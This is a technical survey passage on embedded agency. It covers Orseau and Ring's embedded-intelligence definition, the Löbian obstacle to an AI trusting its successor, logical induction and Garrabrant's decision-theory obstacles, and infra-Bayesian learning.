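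The definition doesn't limit how much thinking the designers do. If a complete shield fits into the $L$ bits, they can include it from the start, and the heart is worth 1. The best program may then be a wall around a heart, even though it never observes or learns anything. Orseau accepts this consequence and points out in the interview that the framework can also describe stones. The definition ranks initial states by their results, and the best one needs intelligence only if the environment is too varied for $L$ bits of prepared defences.

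### Mortality and the agent's boundary

In this framework, death is a change in some bits, and the utility function determines how bad it is, whereas AIXI always values death at zero. Partial damage, faulty memory and corrupted actions are also changes in bits, so neither they nor death require a separate model. A program can also gain from improving the hardware that runs it, an effect that AIXI can neither predict nor control.

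On the anvil problem, Orseau partly agrees with the AIXI specialists who replied to Bensinger. He says in the interview that an ordinary agent can predict that an anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs, and that it will then receive no more reward. The traditional framework is fairly safe as long as nothing can affect the agent's brain. But heat, a magnetic field or a hacker can change how an artificial agent computes, and the agent will then act differently from how it assumed it would.

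The framework also leaves open where the agent ends and its environment begins. Orseau and Ring note that this boundary may blur as soon as the two begin to interact. In the Game of Life, the heart may drift away from its original cells, and machinery that protects it may spread over the grid. After the start, $\pi_t$ only denotes whatever part of the world the utility function examines. That part can be the whole world, for example if the goal is to have as many live cells as possible. Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or the weights it gives to different times, but do not answer. Orseau adds that it would be hard to identify a single agent if a program copied itself and divided its work among many machines.

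In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Gabriel Leuenberger (2014) tried to answer such questions by replacing programs with complete descriptions of a brain's state. He uses a universal prior for $\rho$ and assumes that a mind knows its present state but not its position in the sequence. He concludes that a mind in state $a$ should value the utility of state $b$ roughly in proportion to $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $a$ into $b$. A person's next moment, a copy and a stranger then differ only in degree. This result depends on his choice of prior and of weights for the positions, which the original framework leaves open.

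### What the definition leaves to its user

Some dualism remains, because the definition describes an embedded program from the point of view of a chooser who is not embedded. Someone still has to find the program with the highest value. Orseau and Ring observe that only the processes that choose the initial program make a genuine choice, and that programmers are themselves part of the environment. But if $\rho$ is a universal mixture, no algorithm can compute the values to compare, so no programmer in a computable world could carry out the selection in full.

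Which program is better also depends on $\rho$. Suppose that building a shield takes one step and has a 10% chance of accidentally destroying the heart. On a grid with gliders, the program that builds is worth 0.72 and the one that does not is worth 0.667. On a quiet grid, they are worth 0.9 and 1. Building is therefore better only if $\rho$ gives the gliders a probability above about 65%. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture adjusted for everything we know about the real world, but admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

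Bill Hibbard regards this as the framework's central problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he points out that a framework that assumes nothing about what agents observe has no rule like AIXI's for working out $\rho$. He proposes an agent that learns from its own history to predict the value of its next action. Like AIQI, it can learn how its computing resources affect its success without planning through future versions of itself. But it brings back the separation between actions and observations.

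No learning theorem follows from the definition either. Solomonoff's convergence result applies to AIXI because AIXI acts on the forecasts of its own mixture. In this framework, the evaluator uses $\rho$ to compare programs, and the best program need not contain $\rho$ or make any forecasts. A guarantee for all environments is also impossible once the environment can read the code. Orseau and Ring show that for any program, some environment recognises it and always gives it reward 0, while giving every other program reward 1. No program can therefore do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

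Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau had answered a similar complaint in 2013 with "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." He wanted a definition closer to the real world, not one that makes theorems easy to prove.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the definition. It is a more accurate specification than AIXI's because it includes constraints that real designers face. As a theory, though, it implies almost nothing about the winning program until someone specifies an environment. AIXI's definition also depends on a prior, but it implies that the agent will explore when information is valuable enough, and no comparable result holds here for every $\rho$.

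In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) assume that the environment is local, in addition to being able to simulate any computer. In a local environment, every part changes by the same rule, which depends on finitely many neighbours, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite group of cells. They prove that if everything outside the group can affect it only through its input cells, the group is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives observations, updates an internal state and acts. The usual boundary between agent and environment is therefore a special case instead of an assumption.

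The size of the group limits what such an agent can remember and compute. Lewandowski and colleagues give it the goal of behaving in ways that become more complex but remain predictable from its past experience. Under this goal, an agent that stops learning is never optimal, however large it is. In their experiments, standard deep neural networks struggled to sustain this behaviour, while networks without nonlinear steps did better as they grew. These results are for one particular goal, whereas Orseau and Ring allow any utility function.

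### Trusting a successor

An embedded agent that tries to calculate the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so it has to reason about its own reasoning. Orseau and Ring say that their definition circumvents this problem. It calculates the value of every program and selects the best one, whether or not that program reasons about itself. This works because the evaluator is not one of the programs. But a program inside the world that has to make the same kind of selection still faces the problem.

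Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an AI deciding what its next version should be. AIXI assumes that its future self will maximise expected utility, but an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework has to treat future versions as part of the environment and find reasons to trust them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, address the separate question of goals. They find self-modification harmless if the agent anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent may still be unable to verify its successor's reasoning.

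The agent in Fallenstein and Soares has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid. Anyone who trusts the axioms can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its default.

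Now suppose the suggestion is to install a slightly improved version with the same design and axioms, which will also act only on valid proofs. To approve it, the agent needs to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. But according to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, a formal theory can prove "if this statement is provable here, then it is true" only if it already proves the statement itself. The agent's axioms would therefore have to prove that every possible action of the successor, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the successor's default. So an agent with ordinary axioms, such as those of set theory, cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

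Adding an axiom of self-trust makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with the procrastination paradox, which does not depend on the details of formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a valid argument that waiting is still fine. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent with ordinary axioms presses the button, but only because it cannot prove that waiting is safe.

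One partial solution uses a series of theories, each of which adds the axiom that everything provable in the one below is true. An agent that starts at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, which can approve one at level 5, but after seven rewrites the agent is at level 0 and can't approve another successor this way.

Fallenstein had constructed a more promising series that runs in the other direction, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove that the next one's theorems are true. The proof covers only claims that something holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check the claim up to any given time. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form in a computable environment, but "Someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no finite wait can refute it. If the environment is computable and the agent discounts later utility, Fallenstein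 and Soares can also put the comparison between two plans into this form. They cut off both sums of utility at finite times and add the most utility that the new plan could still produce. The agent can then approve an unlimited series of rewrites, although each version must use a different theory from the last.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and might by luck approve the best possible policy. Because it can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

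Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically remove the problem. A probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle suffers from almost the same procrastination paradox. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their own properties over time. Its results concern versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Another approach, used in logical induction, is to let an agent be uncertain about its own mathematical conclusions and ask how far it can trust its later beliefs.

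## Logical induction: rational belief without unlimited deduction

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such probabilities and a program that meets it. The theory concerns the last of AIXI's four failures, its assumption of unlimited computation.

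### Why a Bayesian cannot doubt a calculation

Someone can know exactly which program a computer runs and still be unable to predict its output. The output may depend on a coin toss they did not see, whose result they can learn only by observation. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which they could work out by thought alone but haven't. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. AIXI has none, because it weighs each program by what the program would print, however long the calculation takes.

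The laws of probability rule out logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and must give the claim probability 0 if the digit is not a 7, so no prior allows the natural answer of 1/10.

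If the law applies only after someone has proved that A implies B, it gives no guidance about the probabilities before the proof. For instance, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, mathematicians had some reason to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, but the relaxed law doesn't determine how much more confident.

The usual defence of the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument. If a person's betting odds break the laws, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets on which the person is certain to lose. But a bookmaker who has worked out a mathematical fact can also beat anyone who is unsure of it, so being safe from every bookmaker requires knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but consider only bookmakers whose strategies can be computed efficiently. They replace AIXI's requirement that rational beliefs come from a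 Bayesian mixture with the requirement that no such strategy can profit from them without limit.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

The definition treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The definition has four parts:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list for day $n$ may contain everything that one can prove from the axioms of arithmetic in at most $n$ characters.
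- A market is a program that sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\varphi$ on every day $n$.
- A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, in a time that grows at most polynomially with $n$. The strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and these numbers must change continuously with the prices.
- A world is plausible on day $n$ if it makes every sentence true or false in a way that agrees with the published theorems and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

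A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above, so that it risks a fixed sum and can gain any amount. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices $\varphi$ at 0.4 and its negation $\neg\varphi$ at 0.5 every day. Each day, a trader buys one share of each for \$0.90. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two shares is worth \$1, so the trader gains \$0.10 a day without risk. This strategy exploits the market whether or not $\varphi$ is true, even if nobody ever proves or refutes it. If the market corrects its prices after 1,000 days, the trader's gain stops at \$100, and the mistake does not prevent the market from being a logical inductor.

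A more careful trader buys $g$ shares each of $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$, where $g = 1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) - \mathbb{P}_n(\neg\varphi)$, and sells them if $g$ is negative. It earns $g^2$ each day, or \$0.01 at the prices above. In a logical inductor, the sum of these daily profits must therefore be finite, so $g$ shrinks to zero. The same argument works if the trader considers a different sentence each day.

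Other trades become safe only after a proof. Suppose a trader spends \$5 on ten shares of $\varphi$ at \$0.20 each and ten of $\psi$ at \$0.30 each. At first, it could lose the full \$5, because both sentences are false in some plausible worlds. Once the deductive process outputs "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", the shares are together worth at least \$10 in every plausible world.

### The algorithm

The algorithm has to set prices that defeat every efficient trader, although there are infinitely many and their orders depend on the prices.

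1. **List the traders.** No program can determine which other programs always run in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists pairs of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program only for the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Trader $k$ starts on day $k$.
2. **Cap their budgets.** For each budget of $b$ dollars, a copy of the trader scales down any order that could lose more than it has left. For example, if a trader with a budget of \$5 may already have lost \$3 and its next order could lose another \$4 in the same world, the algorithm halves the order.
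3. **Combine them.** The algorithm multiplies the orders of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$ and adds up all the orders. Even if every trader loses its whole budget, the combined trader loses at most $\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$ dollars.
4. **Find stable prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader either places no order, buys only at \$1 or sells only at \$0. It can't profit from such trades in any world.

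Stable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The proof uses a rule that adds the number of shares ordered to each sentence's price and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because the traders' strategies are, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. If the combined trader buys a sentence at those prices, that sentence's price must already be 1.

For example, suppose there are two traders, with equal weight for simplicity. One buys $g$ shares each of $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$, as above. The other buys $0.3 - \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ shares of $\varphi$, or sells shares if this number is negative.

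| Price of $\varphi$ | Price of $\neg\varphi$ | Combined order for $\varphi$ | Combined order for $\neg\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | buy 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | sell 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is stable. The first trader's strategy fixes the sum of the prices, and the second determines how to divide it.

The program finds approximately stable prices by trying sets of fractions until the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Its total gain therefore never reaches \$1. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do the same, and a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains would outweigh the combined trader's possible loss of \$2. The combined trader's gains would then be unlimited too, contradicting the \$1 limit. The proof that a universal mixture dominates its members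 is similar, since it also relies on each member's fixed share of the total. But a trader can correct one kind of mistake and ignore everything else, whereas a member of Solomonoff's mixture has to predict the whole sequence.

### Learning faster than proof

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a reasoner under logical uncertainty should have. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property being proved.

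The price of every sentence converges to a limit, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)$, because a trader could exploit a price that kept moving between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 by repeatedly buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one. The limits obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms don't settle.

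Convergence alone is easy to achieve, since a program could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs appear. Suppose an efficient program lists theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$. Then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ converges to 1, even if the proof of $\varphi_n$ is too long for the deductive process to find by day $n$. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share of $\varphi_n$ whenever its price fell below, say, \$0.90, wait for the proof and earn at least \$0.10 each time.

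For example, a very slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. By day $n$, a logical inductor learns to expect one of these three outputs on input $n$, long before anyone could finish running the program. The probabilities it assigns to the three outputs also come to add up to 1, even if it cannot tell which is correct.

Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. Suppose the $n$th sentence states that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with $n$ that nobody can calculate the digit in time. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can select a subsequence in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten, the price of the $n$th sentence converges to 0.1 as $n$ grows.

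Calibration is harder to guarantee. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it assigns probability 0.8 are true. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a group are true or all are false. A probability of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next group is false, the share falls to 10% or less.

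The calibration theorem allows for such swings. It applies to sentences that an efficient program can list and that the axioms eventually settle. If the market gives infinitely many of them prices between $a$ and $b$, and the share of true sentences among these converges, the limit lies between $a$ and $b$. If the share keeps swinging, it still comes arbitrarily close to this range infinitely often. When an efficient program can compute each outcome before the next prediction is due, a stronger theorem shows that the average error goes to zero.

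### Solomonoff induction as a limit

The same market can predict observations. Add new symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language, about which the axioms imply nothing, and interpret them as the bits of a sequence. Let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence that these bits begin with the string $x$. There is a constant $C > 0$ such that

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x) \geq C \cdot M(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

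where $M$ is Solomonoff's universal mixture. The limit of a logical inductor therefore has the same kind of convergence guarantee as $M$. The guarantee does not extend to the prices on any given day, which may still be far from their limits.

The reverse inequality is false, because $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives some sequences much more probability than $M$ does, such as those that label every sentence of arithmetic true or false consistently with the axioms. Since $M$ is lower semicomputable, if it gave such sequences positive probability, a random program could print one with positive probability, which is known to be impossible. For the same reason, updating $M$ on the axioms of arithmetic one at a time does not give a theory of logical uncertainty. As axioms are added, the probability that $M$ gives to all of them together goes to zero, so its conditional probabilities may become unreliable.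 The limit $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ avoids this because it is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

One might want a reasoner to become certain that a rule holds for all numbers once it has seen enough examples, but this conflicts with computability. Hutter and three co-authors defined probabilities with this property in 2013, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can approximate them. A logical inductor doesn't have the property. For any given length, it learns to be almost certain that no proof of that length derives a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic, but the probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length stays below 1.

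### Sentences about the market's own prices

Since the market is a program, the language can describe its prices, and a logical inductor learns to predict its own. For any efficiently listed sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$, the market also prices, on day $n$, the claim that the price of $\varphi_n$ that day lies between $a$ and $b$. As $n$ grows, the price of this claim approaches 1 on days when the price of $\varphi_n$ is clearly inside the range, and 0 on days when it is clearly outside. The margin that counts as "clearly" is always positive but shrinks to zero over time.

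Suppose a sentence $\chi_n$ is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 0.8. If the price is 0.7, the sentence is true and traders profit by buying it. If the price is 0.9, it is false and they profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 0.8, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.8 it will be on. To any such trader, the sentence looks true about 80% of the time.

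A reflective oracle handles a similar paradox by randomising its answer. A logical inductor's price is calculated by a deterministic program, and each $\chi_n$ is definitely true or false. The apparent randomness comes from the traders' limited computing power. Both solutions need some continuity, but in different places. Programs that consult a reflective oracle cannot access the exact probability of its answer. The sentence $\chi_n$ depends on the exact price, but this does not break the market because only the traders have to respond continuously to prices. An oracle's answers must be correct, whereas a price of 0.8 for a false sentence is acceptable if no trader could have exploited it.

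### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor's price for a sentence on day $n$ approaches its expected price for that sentence on a later day. It therefore can't indefinitely give a class of sentences low prices while its expected prices for them the next day are higher. The later day can be any $f(n) > n$, as long as a program can compute $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$.

A stronger theorem concerns what the market would believe if it learned its later price. Let $I_n$ be 0 if the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$ is at most $p$, and let it rise in a straight line to 1 as that price goes from $p$ to slightly above $p$. Write $\mathbb{E}_n$ for the market's expectation on day $n$, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ for a quantity that is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. Then, with an error that vanishes as $n$ grows,

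$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\, I_n\big] \;\geq\; p\;\mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big].$$

Roughly, conditional on a logical inductor later assigning a sentence a probability above 0.95, its current probability for that sentence is at least 0.95.

$I_n$ must rise gradually because, with a sharp cut-off, the theorem would require the market to defer to its later prices even when it should not. For example, let $\varphi_n$ be true exactly when its price on day $f(n)$ is below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, $\varphi_n$ is false, so the market should not defer to it.

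This result is a probabilistic version of the self-trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for formal proof, since the market can rely on its later conclusions without becoming inconsistent. But the theorem covers only beliefs. An agent that has to approve a successor also needs reasons to trust the successor's choices, and logical induction contains no theory of choice.

### What the theorems leave open

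The theorems describe only what happens eventually, and the criterion does not limit how wrong the prices can be on any single day. A logical inductor with all its prices on day 23 reset to zero is still a logical inductor.

No program can compute, for every sentence and every level from 0.99 up to but not including 1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level if the sentence is a theorem. If one could, we could determine whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price eventually stays below some level short of 1, and a price below that level after the computed day shows that the sentence is not a theorem. But Turing's result on halting programs implies that no such general test exists for theories of arithmetic.

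The algorithm is also impractical. To check one set of prices, it examines every combination of true and false for the sentences being traded. For 40 sentences, that can mean about a trillion combinations, and it may have to check many sets of prices each day. It also has to simulate a growing number of traders. A logical inductor can thus avoid being exploited by traders that use much less computing time than it does, which is a weaker achievement than making the best use of a fixed amount of computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this and compare their algorithm with Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but has inspired practical ways to combine forecasts. They suggest trying a small set of very simple traders in a limited subject, with prices found by standard approximation methods.

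The algorithm also gives someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture no way to make it concentrate on related sentences. Another problem is reasoning about what would follow from a falsehood. Before a proof of Fermat's last theorem appears, the algorithm may assign sensible probabilities to what would follow if the theorem were false, but no theorem guarantees this. Afterwards, the probability that it is false goes to zero, and probabilities conditional on its being false may be meaningless. An agent that calculates its own choice faces the same problem when it asks what would happen if it chose differently.

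### The five and the ten

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant, first author of the 2016 paper, describes two difficulties for agents that use a logical inductor. In the simplest case, an agent can take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. It uses its market to estimate how much money it will get given each choice, and takes the option with the higher estimate.

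This agent may take \$5 every day. A trader can bet on what happens if the agent takes \$10 by buying and selling shares whose payoffs cancel out if it doesn't. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that the agent will get \$5 if it takes the \$5 and nothing if it takes the \$10. The agent then takes the \$5. The first bet is correct and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat this forever. The market remains a logical inductor, because nobody can profit by betting against a claim about what happens if the agent takes \$10 when it never does.

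Self-AIXI has the same problem on its island, where it never learns that it would swim. The order in which the algorithm lists its traders matters here, much as an unlucky choice of universal machine matters for AIXI. A commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out that this case can be solved if the market respects logic exactly and gives proven statements probability 1, since the agent can prove what each choice yields. The problem remains wherever an agent has to learn the results of its choices from experience.

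Exploration helps, as it does for Self-AIXI. If the agent takes each option at least 1% of the time, at moments that the market can't predict, false bets about the ten lose money and the agent learns to take it. But random exploration can be disastrous if one of the options is dangerous, and it can also lead the agent to a worse policy. Suppose the agent also receives \$100 times the probability that its own market assigns to it taking the five. An agent that usually takes the five would get about \$5 + \$99 = \$104 a day, and one that usually takes the ten would get about \$10 + \$1 = \$11. But the market's probability is already fixed when the agent acts each day, so a random switch to the ten always brings \$5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the ten and ends up with about \$11 a day.

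For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so they score higher than cooperating would. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection, but the agent treats this as unrelated to its own choice.

### No prior to return to

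Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns choices that an agent should have made before it learned something. For example, suppose an agent sees whether a fair coin landed on 0 or 1, then takes either \$5 or \$10. A powerful predictor does not see the coin but knows how the agent would respond to each result. When the coin lands on 1, the agent receives another \$100 if it would have taken the \$5 after a 0.

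The best plan is to take the five after a 0 and the ten after a 1, for an average of (\$5 + \$110)/2 = \$57.50. But after a 0, the agent can no longer receive the bonus, so it takes the ten. After a 1, it can't change what it would have done after a 0. So it always takes the ten and never receives the bonus. Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. For instance, people who want to be able to keep a secret may refuse to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide.

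The agent would do better to commit before it sees the coin, so it has a reason to replace its own decision rule. A Bayesian agent can avoid this by following updateless decision theory and using its prior to choose a plan. Nobody knew how to do the same with a logical inductor. Its early prices may be nonsense, and its later ones already reflect the results of calculations that the agent would need to forget. Universal inductors, a related design, were meant to supply a usable prior but did not work for this purpose.

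### Later work

Follow-up posts explored both obstacles. One in August 2017 proposed exploration that becomes so rare that its long-run frequency is zero, and another in March 2018 described a difficulty with this. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead applied the idea of induction directly to choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions, which may involve bets on remote digits of π or worlds that contain a description of the agent. The agent considers all efficiently computable hypotheses about how to choose, tests each one infinitely often, and follows those that correctly predict high rewards.

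This theory supplies the rule for action that logical induction lacks, and it doesn't require the agent to know all the consequences of its beliefs. It also abandons the attempt to derive good choices from good beliefs alone. However, testing hypotheses infinitely often is a form of exploration, so the theory seems best suited to worlds where a bad choice does no permanent harm.

The problem of untaken actions also affects real prediction markets. Under futarchy, the proposal to let such markets choose policies, bets on the results of a policy are void if nobody adopts it, just like the bets about taking \$10. A June 2025 comment on an essay about futarchy cited Garrabrant's post.

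*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, recommends logical induction for the narrower task of predicting whether another program will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Some programs cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed limit, that the other program will cooperate. A search that ends without a proof gives such a program no information. A logical inductor can instead assign a probability to the sentence "the other program cooperates" and improve it while the search continues. The program still needs a rule for acting on that probability, and if the other program's choice depends on predictions of that choice, both of Garrabrant's obstacles can return.

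## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose world is too complex to be among their hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician now at the Technion in Israel, and Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, introduced it in 2020. Reflective oracles enlarge an agent's hypothesis class to include the other agents in its world. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still consider the grain of truth problem open, because they want a general and natural class that contains its own learner. Infra-Bayesianism instead allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, such as how cars move but not what each driver will decide.

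Infra-Bayesianism replaces AIXI's definition of rational choice, since its agent does not maximise expected reward under a single mixture. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel added infra-Bayesian physicalism, which applies the theory to an agent that is part of its world.

### Choosing by the worst case

A hypothesis is a closed convex set $\Psi$ of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every average of its members. The agent values an action with reward $r$ at its lowest expected reward over the set,

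$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[r] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r],$$

and picks the action with the highest value. The differences between members represent Knightian uncertainty, to which the agent assigns no probabilities.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two levers that each yield 1 or nothing. The first lever's chance of yielding 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. Both chances can change at every step for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent values each lever at its lowest possible chance, 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so it always pulls the second. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the chances, and with a uniform prior it expects 0.5 and 0.6 and makes the same choice. If the first lever's upper limit were 1, this Bayesian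 agent would expect 0.65 from it and switch, while the infra-Bayesian agent would still pull the second.

Learning from observations takes more care than in Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent names red or black before someone draws a ball, and wins 1 if the ball is yellow or has the named colour. Naming black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, and naming red only 1/3. Now suppose the agent may choose after learning that the ball isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, red has a probability of at least 1/3, but black could have a probability of 0, so the agent would name red even though it had planned to name black.

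Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by recording the expected reward, under each distribution, from the outcomes now ruled out. If yellow had probability $y$, naming red is worth $1/3 + y$ and naming black is worth $(2/3 - y) + y = 2/3$, before a rescaling that does not affect the choice. The worst case for red is still 1/3, so the agent names black. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy credits an equivalent rule to earlier work by Gilboa and Schmeidler.

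### The copying rule as a hypothesis

Consider the rule that each percept copies the preceding action, while the actions are arbitrary. No single distribution over histories can express this, because it would also have to assign probabilities to the actions. A set can:

$$\Psi_{\text{copy}} = \{\mu : \mu(e_t = a_t) = 1 \text{ for every } t\}$$

The set contains a distribution in which a fair coin determines the actions, one in which every action is 1, and every other distribution that obeys the rule.

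Bad guesses about the actions can stop a Bayesian from learning the rule that percepts always copy actions. Suppose 90% of the actions are 1, and the Bayesian has two hypotheses about the whole history. In the first, percepts always copy actions, but the actions are fair coin tosses. In the second, each action has the correct 0.9 probability of being 1, but each percept has only a 0.9 chance of copying the action. The first hypothesis has one bit of surprise per cycle, while the second has on average 0.47 bits for the action and 0.15 for the percept. After 100 cycles, the evidence favours the second by about 38 bits, and the Bayesian continues to expect copying errors that never occur. A larger class may contain a better hypothesis, but Wyeth and Hutter showed that even joint AIXI's universal mixture can fail to learn this rule if an adversary picks the actions.

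In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) proved that partial hypotheses avoid this failure. For any countable list of them, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every hypothesis on the list that the true process satisfies. For the copying rule, the predicted probability that a percept will match its action goes to 1, for the next cycle and for any fixed number of cycles ahead. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions after seeing the forecasts.

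The proof adapts the market from logical induction. Each partial hypothesis has gamblers whose bets make money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts violate it. No gambler can make unlimited profits, so the errors must disappear. The theorem also covers rules that involve chance, such as a sensor that shows a random symbol 30% of the time. But it gives no rate of convergence and applies only to predictions, not rewards.

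### Guarantees about reward

A guarantee about reward needs a standard that takes the adversary into account. In a robust bandit problem, the agent chooses an action $x$ in each of $T$ rounds. An adversary then picks any distribution $P$ from the set $h^*(x)$ that the true hypothesis assigns to that action, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from $P$. The agent's regret is

$$R_T = T \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big],$$

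the difference between what an agent that knew the true hypothesis could guarantee and what this agent earns.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved that regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of such problems, but left open when an efficient algorithm could achieve this. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for hypotheses that consist of linear equations between the action and the expected outcome. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. If actions and outcomes are numbers from −1 to 1 and the reward is the outcome, the copying rule is the equation "expected outcome minus action equals zero", so their result covers it. The agent need not predict its own actions, because they are inputs to the hypothesis.

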